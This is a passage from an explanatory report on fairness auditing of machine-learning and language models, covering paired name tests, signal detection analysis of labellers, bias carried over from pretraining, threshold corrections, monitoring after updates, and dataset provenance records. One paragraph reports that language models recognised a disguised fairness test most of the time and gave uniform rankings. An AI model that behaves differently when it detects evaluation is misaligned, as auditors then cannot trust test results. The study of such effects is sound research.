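Sariola and colleagues also tested more extreme conditions. When they removed older applicants who had received callbacks until the age gap in the records doubled, the rebalanced random forest's gap was −0.038 on the recorded labels and +0.133 on the repaired ones. In another experiment, they selected résumés so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers valued. The neural network's gap was −0.11 on the recorded labels and +0.27 on the repaired ones. This second result is less convincing because the published algorithm equalizes callback rates, which randomization no longer justifies when one group has more of a useful skill.

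Few auditors will have such an experiment to draw on. In *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems*, Sariola (2025) acknowledges that many fields lack these data and plans, as a partial substitute, to study bail amounts that judges changed after a request for review. Field experiments also tend to cover only one stage of a decision. Vecchione and colleagues report that only 13 of more than 100 experiments on racial discrimination in hiring followed applicants as far as a job offer, and that those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

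### Expert judgments and later outcomes

Without an experiment, auditors can ask experts to judge a sample of cases again. They should draw the sample themselves, because one supplied by the developer may be unrepresentative.

Bakalar and colleagues describe such a test for posts that may break a policy against bullying. Ordinary labellers judge the posts, and a policy expert judges some of them again. The expert's judgment is treated as correct. An auditor could then compare the labellers' error rates across groups of users, but those rates depend partly on how many easy posts each group writes. A group that often posts "Happy birthday!" will have a low false positive rate even if labellers judge its borderline posts harshly.

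Bakalar and colleagues therefore apply signal detection theory, which assumes that each post gives the labeller an impression of some strength, called the signal. For harmless posts, the signals follow a standard bell curve centred on 0. For bullying posts, they follow a curve of the same width centred on d′, the separation. The labeller answers "bullying" whenever the signal exceeds a threshold t. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

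false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

false negative rate = Φ(t − d′).

An auditor who knows both error rates can solve for the threshold and the separation:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate).

Here are invented results for one labeller and three groups of users:

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Threshold t | Separation d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10% | 20% | 1.28 | 2.12 |
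| Group 2 | 20% | 10% | 0.84 | 2.12 |
| Group 3 | 20% | 40% | 0.84 | 1.09 |

The labeller distinguishes bullying from harmless posts equally well for groups 1 and 2 but needs less evidence to accuse someone in group 2. For group 3, it has trouble telling the two kinds of post apart.

A lower threshold for group 2 is not necessarily unfair. If φ is the share of a group's posts that are bullying, the probability that a post exactly at the threshold is bullying is

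1 / (1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) × exp(d′²/2 − t × d′)).

If 10% of each group's posts are bullying, this probability is 15% for group 1 and 6.5% for group 2, so the labeller is stricter with group 2. But if 22% of group 2's posts are bullying, the probability is 15% for both groups, so the labeller is applying the same standard of proof to both, even though the error rates differ as before. Bakalar and colleagues recommend comparing these probabilities when mistakes are equally harmful in both groups.

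An auditor can also use the results to decide where to look for a cause. If one labeller is too strict, incentives or feedback may help. If labellers in general are too strict with one group, Bakalar and colleagues recommend examining the guidelines and how the company selected the labellers, which a provenance audit would cover. A small separation is harder to interpret, because the posts may be difficult or the labellers may be careless with them. The theory can also fail if a group's posts include many obvious cases and a cluster of ambiguous ones, because two bell curves cannot describe that mixture.

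All of this assumes that the expert is correct. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases for AI agents, reports that expert agreement with its labels was 92% for lending, 88% for hiring and 67% for medical triage. Some of the disagreement in triage was about the categories themselves. The clinician rejected three "do not escalate" labels because triage ranks patients by how urgently they need care and does not turn them away. An auditor who relabels cases should therefore let experts challenge the categories as well as choose between them.

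A later outcome can sometimes replace the expert, as patients' later illnesses did in the health-cost study. It can also show whether a difference in treatment did any harm. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes an earlier audit of emergency triage that used patients' outcomes this way. The audit found harmful changes in priority when a case mentioned psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not when the patient's race, language or insurance changed. Outcomes can be used only if the original decision neither hid nor altered them, which rules out many hospital and lending records.

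### Changing only a name

In a paired test, the auditor submits the same application twice, for example, once under a name common among Black Americans and once under one common among white Americans. If the model's answers differ consistently across many pairs, the name must have affected them. The auditor doesn't need an expert or outcome data to run this test.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to 14 language models. They wrote pairs of applications for 6,006 real job postings and asked each model whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, invited only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points, in favour of white names. A large field experiment with human recruiters had found a gap of 1.6 points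 within the same employer.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models less biased first reversed the gap and then reduced it. That is plausible, but the study included only one model from 2023 and had no access to training data, so it did not establish what caused the change.

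Tests of newer models have found little evidence that they treat demographic groups differently. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In medicine, Young and Matthews gave 24 configurations of 17 models the same descriptions of patients in pain and varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction.

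A null result rules out only disparities large enough for the test to detect. Young and Matthews could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale, but part of their study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their test's sensitivity by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They measured an added disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. They warn readers not to treat their result as a certificate of fairness.

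An auditor also has to know how often a model changes its answer when the request stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a medical AI agent did so in 8.7% of repeated requests. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. So if changing a patient's name alters 15% of the drug decisions, the name may have had no effect. The auditor can measure this baseline, often called the noise floor, by repeating each request unchanged.

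Other features of a test can matter as much as the name. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates, the first one listed gained 0.11 places on average, which was at least comparable to the largest demographic effect in those rankings. Elsewhere in their study, Black and white names had appeared on different applications, and accounting for this reduced an apparent racial difference from 0.32 points to 0.01. Young and Matthews found that the choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same white male patient, one configuration chose the higher opioid dose in 6% of its responses and another in 93%.

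Models may also recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four names and later asked them the purpose of the request. The models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and they had ranked the four candidates equally in every case. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. To get a usable result, the researchers had to disguise the test by mixing applications of different quality.

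### What a matched pair leaves out

The result of a paired test applies only to the cue that the auditor changed. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to compare four ways of signalling that a user was Black or white: a name, a dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit statement. The study measured how each cue changed a model's advice on health, salaries and the law. The same type of cue changed the advice in almost the same way for Black and white users (average correlation 0.98). Between different types of cue for the same group, the correlation was only 0.66. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favour Black users with some cues and white users with others.

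Names are also imperfect signals of race. *AgentFairBench* notes that they suggest social class as well, and that its Hispanic names do not isolate race. Some characteristics rarely show in a name, so a test that changes only names would miss differences in how a model treats them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes two such differences from a study by Omar and colleagues, which gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social and demographic labels. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, and they recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients.

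Adding more cues to an application makes it more realistic but makes the result harder to interpret. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. On average, the estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions than for the female versions. The versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns, with words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. The researchers then swapped the names and pronouns separately from the wording on 300 résumés. Where names and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

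A more basic limitation of matched pairs is that they hold constant many of the things through which discrimination works. *What's in a Name?* (2024) cites an American power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company could not show that a diploma was relevant to the job. A paired test would have found nothing wrong, because two employees with the same education and different names would have received the same answer. Vecchione and colleagues discuss the broader objection that race and gender are bound up with schooling, work history and how other people treat someone, so changing only a name tests only a small part of what race and gender involve.

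Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, make the same point about a model that deletes names before it reads an application. The model would pass any test that changes only names, but could still disadvantage a group through other details. They examined this with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity had little effect on the ratio between groups' selection rates, and a simple classifier could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. The groups' qualifications may also have differed, so the ratios alone do not prove discrimination.

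Paired tests are poorly suited to finding bias in the choice of what a model predicts. The health-cost model did not use race, so changing only a patient's race would not have changed any score.

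## Unfairness that the training data do not predict

A provenance audit would have caught the flaw in the health-cost model that a paired test misses. But even an auditor with complete records of the training data still needs to test the model, because it can serve one group worse than another even when every label is correct. The cause may be how the model learned, where the developer set the threshold, or which people the model is used on.

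### A disparity from correct labels

Suppose the hospital network trains a model on 900 patients from group 1 and 100 from group 2. This time every label is correct, and 40% of each group needs extra care. The model's only input is a blood marker with three levels. Illness tends to raise this marker less in group 2.

| Marker | Group 1: in need | Group 2: in need | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
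| Low | 20 of 400 | 5 of 50 | 6% |
| Medium | 40 of 160 | 20 of 30 | 32% |
| High | 300 of 340 | 15 of 20 | 88% |

The model flags patients at any marker level where more than half need care, so it flags only those with a high marker. It flags 300 of the 360 patients who need care in group 1 (83%), but only 15 of the 40 in group 2 (38%). Two-thirds of group 2's patients with a medium marker need care, but there are too few of them to bring the overall share at that level above half.

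A provenance auditor would find accurate labels and equal rates of need. The auditor might notice that group 2 is small, but could not infer the disparity from size alone, because the model would find 83% of the patients in need in each group if the marker worked the same way in both. Adding data from more patients like those in group 2 would change the model's rule only once there were more than 800 of them. The model would then also flag patients with medium markers, and would find 94% of the patients in need in group 1 and 88% in group 2. But it would wrongly flag 30% of the group 1 patients who do not need care, up from 7%.

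Models can also rely on a *proxy*, a feature such as a postcode that stands in for group membership. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which classifiers exaggerated the bias in their data mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the outcome. Unfairness may also come from compression, in which a developer stores a finished model's parameters less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources. If the lost detail mattered mostly for rare cases, small groups would suffer most. The model may also be used on people who differ from those in its training data. At a second hospital where group 1's patients arrive earlier in their illness, with medium markers, the same model would miss more of them.

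A single threshold can also widen a gap between groups. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, trained a model to predict defaults using 100,000 loans from the platform Lending Club. Borrowers in the lowest income quarter had defaulted 1.44 times as often as those in the highest, but the model predicted default for them 2.78 times as often. It predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers, although 20% had defaulted, and groups whose average risks differ modestly can differ much more in their share of the highest-risk borrowers. The predicted default rates of the two quarters differed by only 2.4 percentage points, so an auditor who subtracted the rates instead of dividing them might have seen no problem.

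### Measuring bias before training

Testing a dataset takes less computation than training a model on it, so a measure of the data that predicted the model's fairness would be useful. *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2024) looked for such a measure by comparing the rates of favourable outcomes between groups, first in the training labels and then in the model's predictions. The 1,600 evaluations covered four types of model, eight combinations of dataset and protected characteristic, and 50 random splits of each dataset.

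When the models trained on 60% of the available training data, the ratio in the labels correlated positively and significantly with the ratio in the predictions in 15 of the 32 cases. The highest correlation was 0.69, for a simple statistical model on the COMPAS data. When the models trained on all the available training data, the correlation was significantly positive in only two cases and significantly negative in five.

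Shome and colleagues infer that models trained on enough data can avoid some of its bias. A simpler explanation is that the full training sets overlapped heavily from one split to the next, so the measure of the data barely varied and was unlikely to correlate with anything. The negative correlations may come from the splitting, since a split that puts more of a group's favourable outcomes in the training set leaves fewer for the test set.

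Shome and colleagues also state that a model cannot be biased against a group if its training data are unbiased. The hospital example contradicts this by their own measure. Its labels are positive for 40% of both groups, but the model flags 38% of group 1 and 20% of group 2.

Ceccon and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they altered one property of the data at a time. The table gives the gap in true positive rates on unaltered test data, averaged over ten runs. Proxy strength measures how well a classifier can infer a person's group from the other features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

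| Dataset and characteristic | Original data | Disadvantaged group removed | 20% of its positive labels changed | All its positive labels changed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Community crime, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| UCI Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
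| German Credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Removing the disadvantaged group entirely made the gap significantly wider only for the X-rays and UCI Adult. Changed labels did the most damage where proxies were strong, because a model that can infer the group learns the false pattern for that group alone. Where proxies are weak, the false labels lower the true positive rate for everyone.

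A gap that survives the removal of a group can still be harmful. In the hospital example, deleting all 100 patients in group 2 would change neither the model's rule nor the gap of 46 percentage points, because the group was already too small to influence the rule. Similarly, the crime dataset had a gap of 0.33 before anyone altered it.

Ceccon and colleagues combine three measures into a "Data Bias Profile": the difference in group sizes, a measure designed to detect label bias, and proxy strength. In a comparison of two datasets, the profile correctly indicated where removing the strongest proxy would reduce unfairness. But two of the three measures require training a classifier, so the profile is partly a test of a model. It also has no threshold for how much bias is too much, and it may not distinguish false labels from real differences between groups.

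### Bias that carries over from pretraining

Developers usually *pretrain* a language model on a large amount of general text, then *fine-tune* it for a task on a smaller dataset. An auditor may have records of only the fine-tuning data, so it matters how much of the model's bias comes from pretraining.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to infer people's occupations from online biographies and, separately, to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they altered the pretrained model's biases by adding random noise, applying a debiasing method, or starting again from random parameters. The disparities after fine-tuning changed little. However strong the debiasing, the occupation model recognised surgeons described as "he" about 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she".

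The fine-tuning data explained more of the disparity than the pretrained model's bias did. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the true positive rate for "she" relative to "he". A reduction in the pretrained model's bias as large as the one debiasing produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative rate.

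But editing the fine-tuning data did not fix the disparities. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation left their pattern almost unchanged (the correlation between before and after was 0.94). Deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay" changed the pattern only if the model had no pretraining. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned from web text to associate such words with insults. An auditor who looked only at the fine-tuning data could not detect this association, because the comments containing those words had been deleted.

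Carry-over is stronger when a developer adapts a model with written instructions, or prompts, which leave its parameters unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured how much four models' choices between two occupations depended on whether a sentence used "he" or "she". Across 40 occupations, each model's bias before prompting correlated with its bias afterward at 0.94 or higher. For other characteristics, the lowest correlations ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status. A high correlation means that the same occupations stay skewed in the same direction, but the skew can still shrink, as it did in Llama 3 70B, where the average bias fell from 22% to 10%.

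Even complete records of the pretraining text would not be enough to predict a model's biases. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other chance elements of training, and measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to a matching one without the stereotype. The overall rate varied by 3.9 percentage points, but the rate for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Some categories in these tests have fewer than 100 pairs of sentences, so part of that spread could be noise.

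The text did matter, because models had stronger stereotyped preferences where the words involved appeared together more often in training, a pattern that emerged very early. But the effects of changing the text were hard to predict. When developers left out Reddit posts, gender scores moved closer to neutral on both of two benchmarks, while race scores moved in opposite directions. Filtering for quality raised the rate of stereotyped preferences by 3.7 points in one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 points in another.

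When training stops can also affect a model's fairness. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia-6.9b, a research model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. The model had to identify the gender of a person in a sentence. After about 80,000 of its 143,000 training steps, it began to do better when the answer was "male" than when it was "female". Stopping there would have cut the gap on the study's fairness measure from 0.73 to 0.05, but would have lowered accuracy on a general language test by 1.7%. Yahia and colleagues found that bias stayed fairly stable after early training, but they measured preferences between sentences, not performance on questions about gender.

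Biderman and colleagues argue that the field lacks a theory connecting training data to behaviour. Developers can forecast a language model's overall prediction error from its size and computing budget, but they have no comparable way to forecast its biases. For example, a developer might want an image generator's pictures of each profession to reflect the real share of women in it. Matching those shares in the training images is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that achieves the goal. Until such a theory exists, a provenance audit can suggest which disparities to test for, but measuring them requires testing the finished model.

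### Corrections that help or harm

Developers often correct a model's outputs without changing its training data. Biderman and colleagues recount that when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. An auditor could not learn of that step from any record of the training images.

For models that make yes-or-no predictions, a common correction is to give each group its own threshold, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. Narla tried this on 21 combinations of model and dataset, using a standard tool to reduce the demographic parity gap. The gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2 and widened in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 0.05. One of those three increases was very small, from 0.018 to 0.019. The largest was from 0.009 to 0.031, in a model for agricultural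 loans.

Most of the failures on large gaps were measurement problems. The COMPAS test data included only one Native American defendant, so that group's rate could only be 0% or 100%. When Narla ignored groups of fewer than 30 people, the correction worked in 13 of the 14 cases. In the remaining case, a random forest that predicted students' results, the gap had grown from 0.235 to 0.363. The tool had chosen its thresholds on the forest's training records, which the forest fitted perfectly. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap fell to 0.007.

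A correction can also meet its target in a harmful way. In the Lending Club model, the correction reduced the ratio between the lowest and highest income quarters from 2.78 to 0.97, but the corrected model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, twice the actual rate. A lender who relied on it would reject many people at every income level who would have repaid. Some of this increase came from the tool's other goal, which gives equal weight to accuracy on people who default and people who do not. Narla did not separate the two effects.

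### Models that change after the audit

A fairness score describes one version of a model on one set of people. If the hospital retrained its model after group 2 had grown past 800 patients, the false positive rate in group 1 would quadruple, even if every new label were correct. Audits can take months, and a company may replace the model in the meantime, as Upstart did.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask which replacements for an audited model would leave the audit result unchanged. The owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and describes the set of models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the current model's demographic parity gap and looks for models in that set with the same gap, within a tolerance ε. A "weak" audit must find one such model, and a "strong" audit must find them all.

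For a weak audit with N possible replacements and an accepted chance of failure δ, the number of decisions required grows in proportion to

(1/ε²) × log(8N/δ).

Halving the tolerance quadruples the required sample, while multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds comparatively little. For an infinite set of models, the required sample size depends on how many different patterns of treatment between groups the models can produce. Ajarra and Basu prove that this quantity is never larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of models is. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite sample is enough. In experiments with 1,000 decisions, their method estimated the gap to within about 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on student data.

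An approved replacement preserves only the measure the auditor chose. The hospital's original model flags the 20 patients in group 2 with high markers, 15 of whom need care. A replacement that flagged 20 patients with low markers instead would have the same demographic parity gap, but only about two of those patients would need care.

The alternative is to keep measuring. Narla proposes a monitor that adds up the amounts by which the gap exceeds 0.11 and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. Successive gaps of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.17 would add 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, so the alarm would sound at the third check. Of the 21 corrected models, the monitor flagged nine within two checks of deployment because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged another five after seven or eight checks of simulated deterioration. Narla set the size of that deterioration in advance, so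 the test does not show how often real models drift. Because this monitor uses only predictions, it would not detect that the hospital's model was missing more sick patients in one group if the share of patients the model flagged stayed the same.

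## Recording where data came from and what was done to them

When a monitor raises an alarm or an audit finds a gap, how far an investigator can get in finding the cause depends on what people recorded while making the data. Better records would have spared Ding and colleagues their search for the source of UCI Adult, and would have let an auditor trace the diagnostic codes in the Tasmanian hospitals.

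### Datasheets, data statements and data cards

The simplest record is a document that accompanies the dataset. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the *datasheet*, a list of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. In the same year Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the *data statement* for collections of text, which includes more detail about people. It covers the speakers, the annotators, the language variety and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. With a data statement for the tweets that Sap and colleagues studied, users would have known how much of the text was in African American English and who had rated it.

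*Data cards* are shorter summaries of a whole dataset. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets, provides a template with five sections, including one on the dataset's creation.

Many creators leave out what a provenance auditor most needs. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four sites:

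| Information on the page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the data | 95% |
| Number of records | 90% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| When they collected the data | 19% |
| Who did the sampling, cleaning or labelling | 11% |
| Corrections of known errors | 0% |

The study first appeared in 2023, so some pages may have improved since. It also covered only the download pages. A paper about a dataset may give more detail, but many users will see only the page. When a page has no place for corrections, they could easily miss one like Grömping's for the German Credit dataset.

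The design of a site's form strongly affects what people record. All 25 datasets on the site OpenML had information about missing values, and none of the 25 on Hugging Face did. Recommended ways to split the data into training and test portions appeared for 23 of the Hugging Face datasets and 3 of the OpenML ones. All 11 pages with information about who processed the data were on Hugging Face, whose template has tags for that information. A site could therefore improve documentation by adding a field for raters and the instructions they were given.

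A completed form can still contain very little information. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 Hugging Face cards and found all five sections in 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. It identified sections by their titles, whereas *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) looked at what cards contained and found information about annotators in only 12% and about the source of the data in 18%. Complete documentation can also be inaccurate, as was the full table of codes that came with the German Credit dataset.

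### One toxicity label as a PROV record

A datasheet describes a dataset as a whole, so a developer cannot use it to find out why a particular post has the label "toxic". That requires a record for each item, preferably in a form that software can search. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model for such records. It has three basic parts. An *entity* is a thing, such as a post, a vote or a label. An *activity* is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as rating a post. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity.

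Here is an invented record for one post:

| Entity | Content | Activity that produced it | What the activity used | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 17 | Text of a public post | Search, 4 March | List of search terms | Data team |
| Instructions 2 | Guidelines and a picture of the rating screen | Revision, 6 March | Instructions 1 | Data team |
| Vote 1 | Toxic | Rating 1, 9 March | Post 17, Instructions 2 | Rater 1 |
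| Vote 2 | Toxic | Rating 2, 9 March | Post 17, Instructions 2 | Rater 2 |
| Vote 3 | Not toxic | Rating 3, 9 March | Post 17, Instructions 2 | Rater 3 |
| Vote 4 | Toxic | Rating 4, 10 March | Post 17, Instructions 2 | Rater 4 |
| Vote 5 | Not toxic | Rating 5, 10 March | Post 17, Instructions 2 | Rater 5 |
| Label 1 | Toxic | Merging, 12 March | Votes 1 to 5, majority rule | Data team's script |
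| Label 2 | Not toxic | Review, 2 May | Post 17, Label 1 | Reviewer A |

PROV breaks a table like this into short statements, each linking two items. In slightly simplified notation, four of them are:

```
used(rating1, post17)
wasGeneratedBy(vote1, rating1)
wasAssociatedWith(rating1, rater1)
wasDerivedFrom(label2, label1)
```

A program can follow these links in either direction. It can start from Label 2 and find the review, the earlier label and all five votes. It can also start from Instructions 2 and list every label in the dataset that depended on them, which would be useful if someone later found a mistake in the instructions. A typical dataset would keep only the last value, "not toxic".

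An auditor with thousands of such records could detect several of the failures that a fairness score misses. The record keeps the 3–2 split behind Label 1, so the auditor can recalculate the label under another voting rule. The screenshot shows whether raters saw the author's dialect or a model's suggested answer before they voted. If a model had produced the label, the record would list it as the agent, so nobody would mistake its work for an expert's. The auditor could also count how often reviewers overturned labels on each group's posts. In the hospital, a similar record for the breathless woman would show that her 0 came from a diagnostic code and three clinicians' opinions, with no blood culture among the inputs.

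But a record can be complete and accurate and still describe a bad label. For the Indian students' recordings, it would list each transcriber, the instruction not to correct grammar and the finished transcript. The auditor would have to listen to the recordings to discover that transcribers had corrected the grammar anyway. If five raters share a prejudice against a dialect, the record would contain five honest ratings of "toxic". For the health-cost model, the record would correctly list medical costs as the label but would not show the racial gap in spending. For training data generated by another model, it would identify that model but not the traits it might pass on.

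Records also get separated from the data they describe. To prevent this, Vonderhaar and colleagues write the record into the image file, using JSON-LD, a text format that can reuse terms from public vocabularies. They demonstrated this on a generated picture of two dogs, with a record they had compiled by hand. They expect that software could collect the information automatically, but warn that storing and searching the records for hundreds of thousands of images may be difficult.

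### Following rows through cleaning code

Post 17 changed because people made decisions about it, but many other changes to training data happen in code that joins tables, drops rows and fills in blanks. One line of that code can affect thousands of people. In *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter describe mlinspect, a tool that tracks such changes automatically. They argue that most data scientists are too busy to add their own logging.

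The tool works on ordinary Python programs. It first converts the program into a graph of operations, such as "join these tables" or "keep these rows". While the program runs, the tool gives rows a hidden identifier before steps that might drop or reorder them, matches each output row to its input, and then removes the identifier. It can therefore keep track of each person's age group even after the program has deleted the age column. At every step, it compares the groups' shares before and after, and it warns the user if a share changes by more than a chosen threshold. The extra work grows only in proportion to the number of rows.

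Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *mlinspect*, give an example with four people, two aged 60 and two aged 20. A line of code that doesn't use age keeps only the people in one postal area. This removes one of the 20-year-olds, so the share of 60-year-olds rises from 50% to about 67%.

Removing incomplete records can do the same on a larger scale. Suppose the hospital network has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 400 in each group need extra care. This time every label is correct, but group 2's patients change hospitals more often, especially when they are sick, so more of their records have gaps. The data team writes one line of code that drops every incomplete record:

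| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Records before the filter | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| – of these, in need | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
| Incomplete records | 100 | 400 |
| – of these, in need | 40 | 240 |
| Records after the filter | 900 | 600 |
| – of these, in need | 360 (40%) | 160 (27%) |

Group 2's share of the data falls from 50% to 40%. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, mlinspect would warn the team and highlight the line of code that caused the drop.

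A fairness audit on the filtered data could miss the problem. Suppose the model finds 80% of the patients in need who have complete records in each group, which is 288 of 360 in group 1 and 128 of 160 in group 2. The true positive rates are equal. But the hospital will also use the model on patients with gaps in their records. If it finds 40% of the patients in need whose records have gaps, the overall true positive rates are 76% in group 1 (304 of 400) and 56% in group 2 (224 of 400).

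Checking only group shares would miss some harmful filters. Another filter could remove 200 people from each group and leave the split at 50–50. If 80 of the 200 removed from group 1 were in need and all 200 removed from group 2 were, recorded need would be 40% in group 1 and 25% in group 2. The team should therefore track every combination of group and label. The mistake in ProPublica's COMPAS file was also a filter that depended on the outcome.

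Filling in missing values can cause other errors. In Grafberger and colleagues' example patient program, one step replaces missing values with the most common value, so patients of unknown race are counted in the largest racial group. The software that Simson and colleagues built for fairness datasets can drop incomplete rows or whole columns, but by default it replaces missing categorical values with a placeholder, so users can still tell which values were missing.

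Lineage tools can also help explain a puzzling result. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) describes one such tool and applies it to questions from an online forum. One user could not understand why a model's accuracy was misleadingly high. The cause was an unbalanced dataset, and the tool can show how a later rebalancing step changes the data.

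A warning from mlinspect identifies a change, but people must decide whether it is justified. Dropping patients from distant counties may be right if the hospital will never treat them. The tool also works only with code that uses supported libraries, and it starts at the first file the program reads. If a hospital deleted records before sending the file, mlinspect would treat the remaining patients as the whole population.

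### What the Data Provenance Initiative found

For datasets that are already in circulation, somebody has to reconstruct the history. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has done this for thousands of them, concentrating on licences and sources. In their first audit, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers use to fine-tune language models. They read the original papers and web pages to find each dataset's licence, then compared it with the entries on three popular sites:

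| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence on the site | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Same category as the researchers found | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Too permissive, by the researchers' count | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Wrongly or doubtfully marked as open to commercial use | 9% | 15% | 2% |

The researchers' own search found no licence for 31% of the datasets, so more than half of the missing entries were licences that the sites or their users had left out. The third row also counts datasets that have a restrictive licence but for which the site listed none. The last row, calculated from the audit's counts, includes only datasets that the site marked as open to commercial use but for which the researchers found a restriction or no licence at all. A common cause was that people took the licence on a project's code to cover its data.

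The second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,916 datasets: 3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video. It found no licence documentation for 19% of the text datasets, 14% of the speech datasets and 36% of the video datasets. The researchers also checked the terms of the original sources. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the text by volume came from datasets with at least one source that restricted commercial use. The corresponding shares by volume were 78% for speech and 99% for video. Many text datasets included output from OpenAI's models, whose terms forbid using it to build competing models, while most speech and video came from YouTube. Whether such terms bind people who obtained the data from someone else is disputed.

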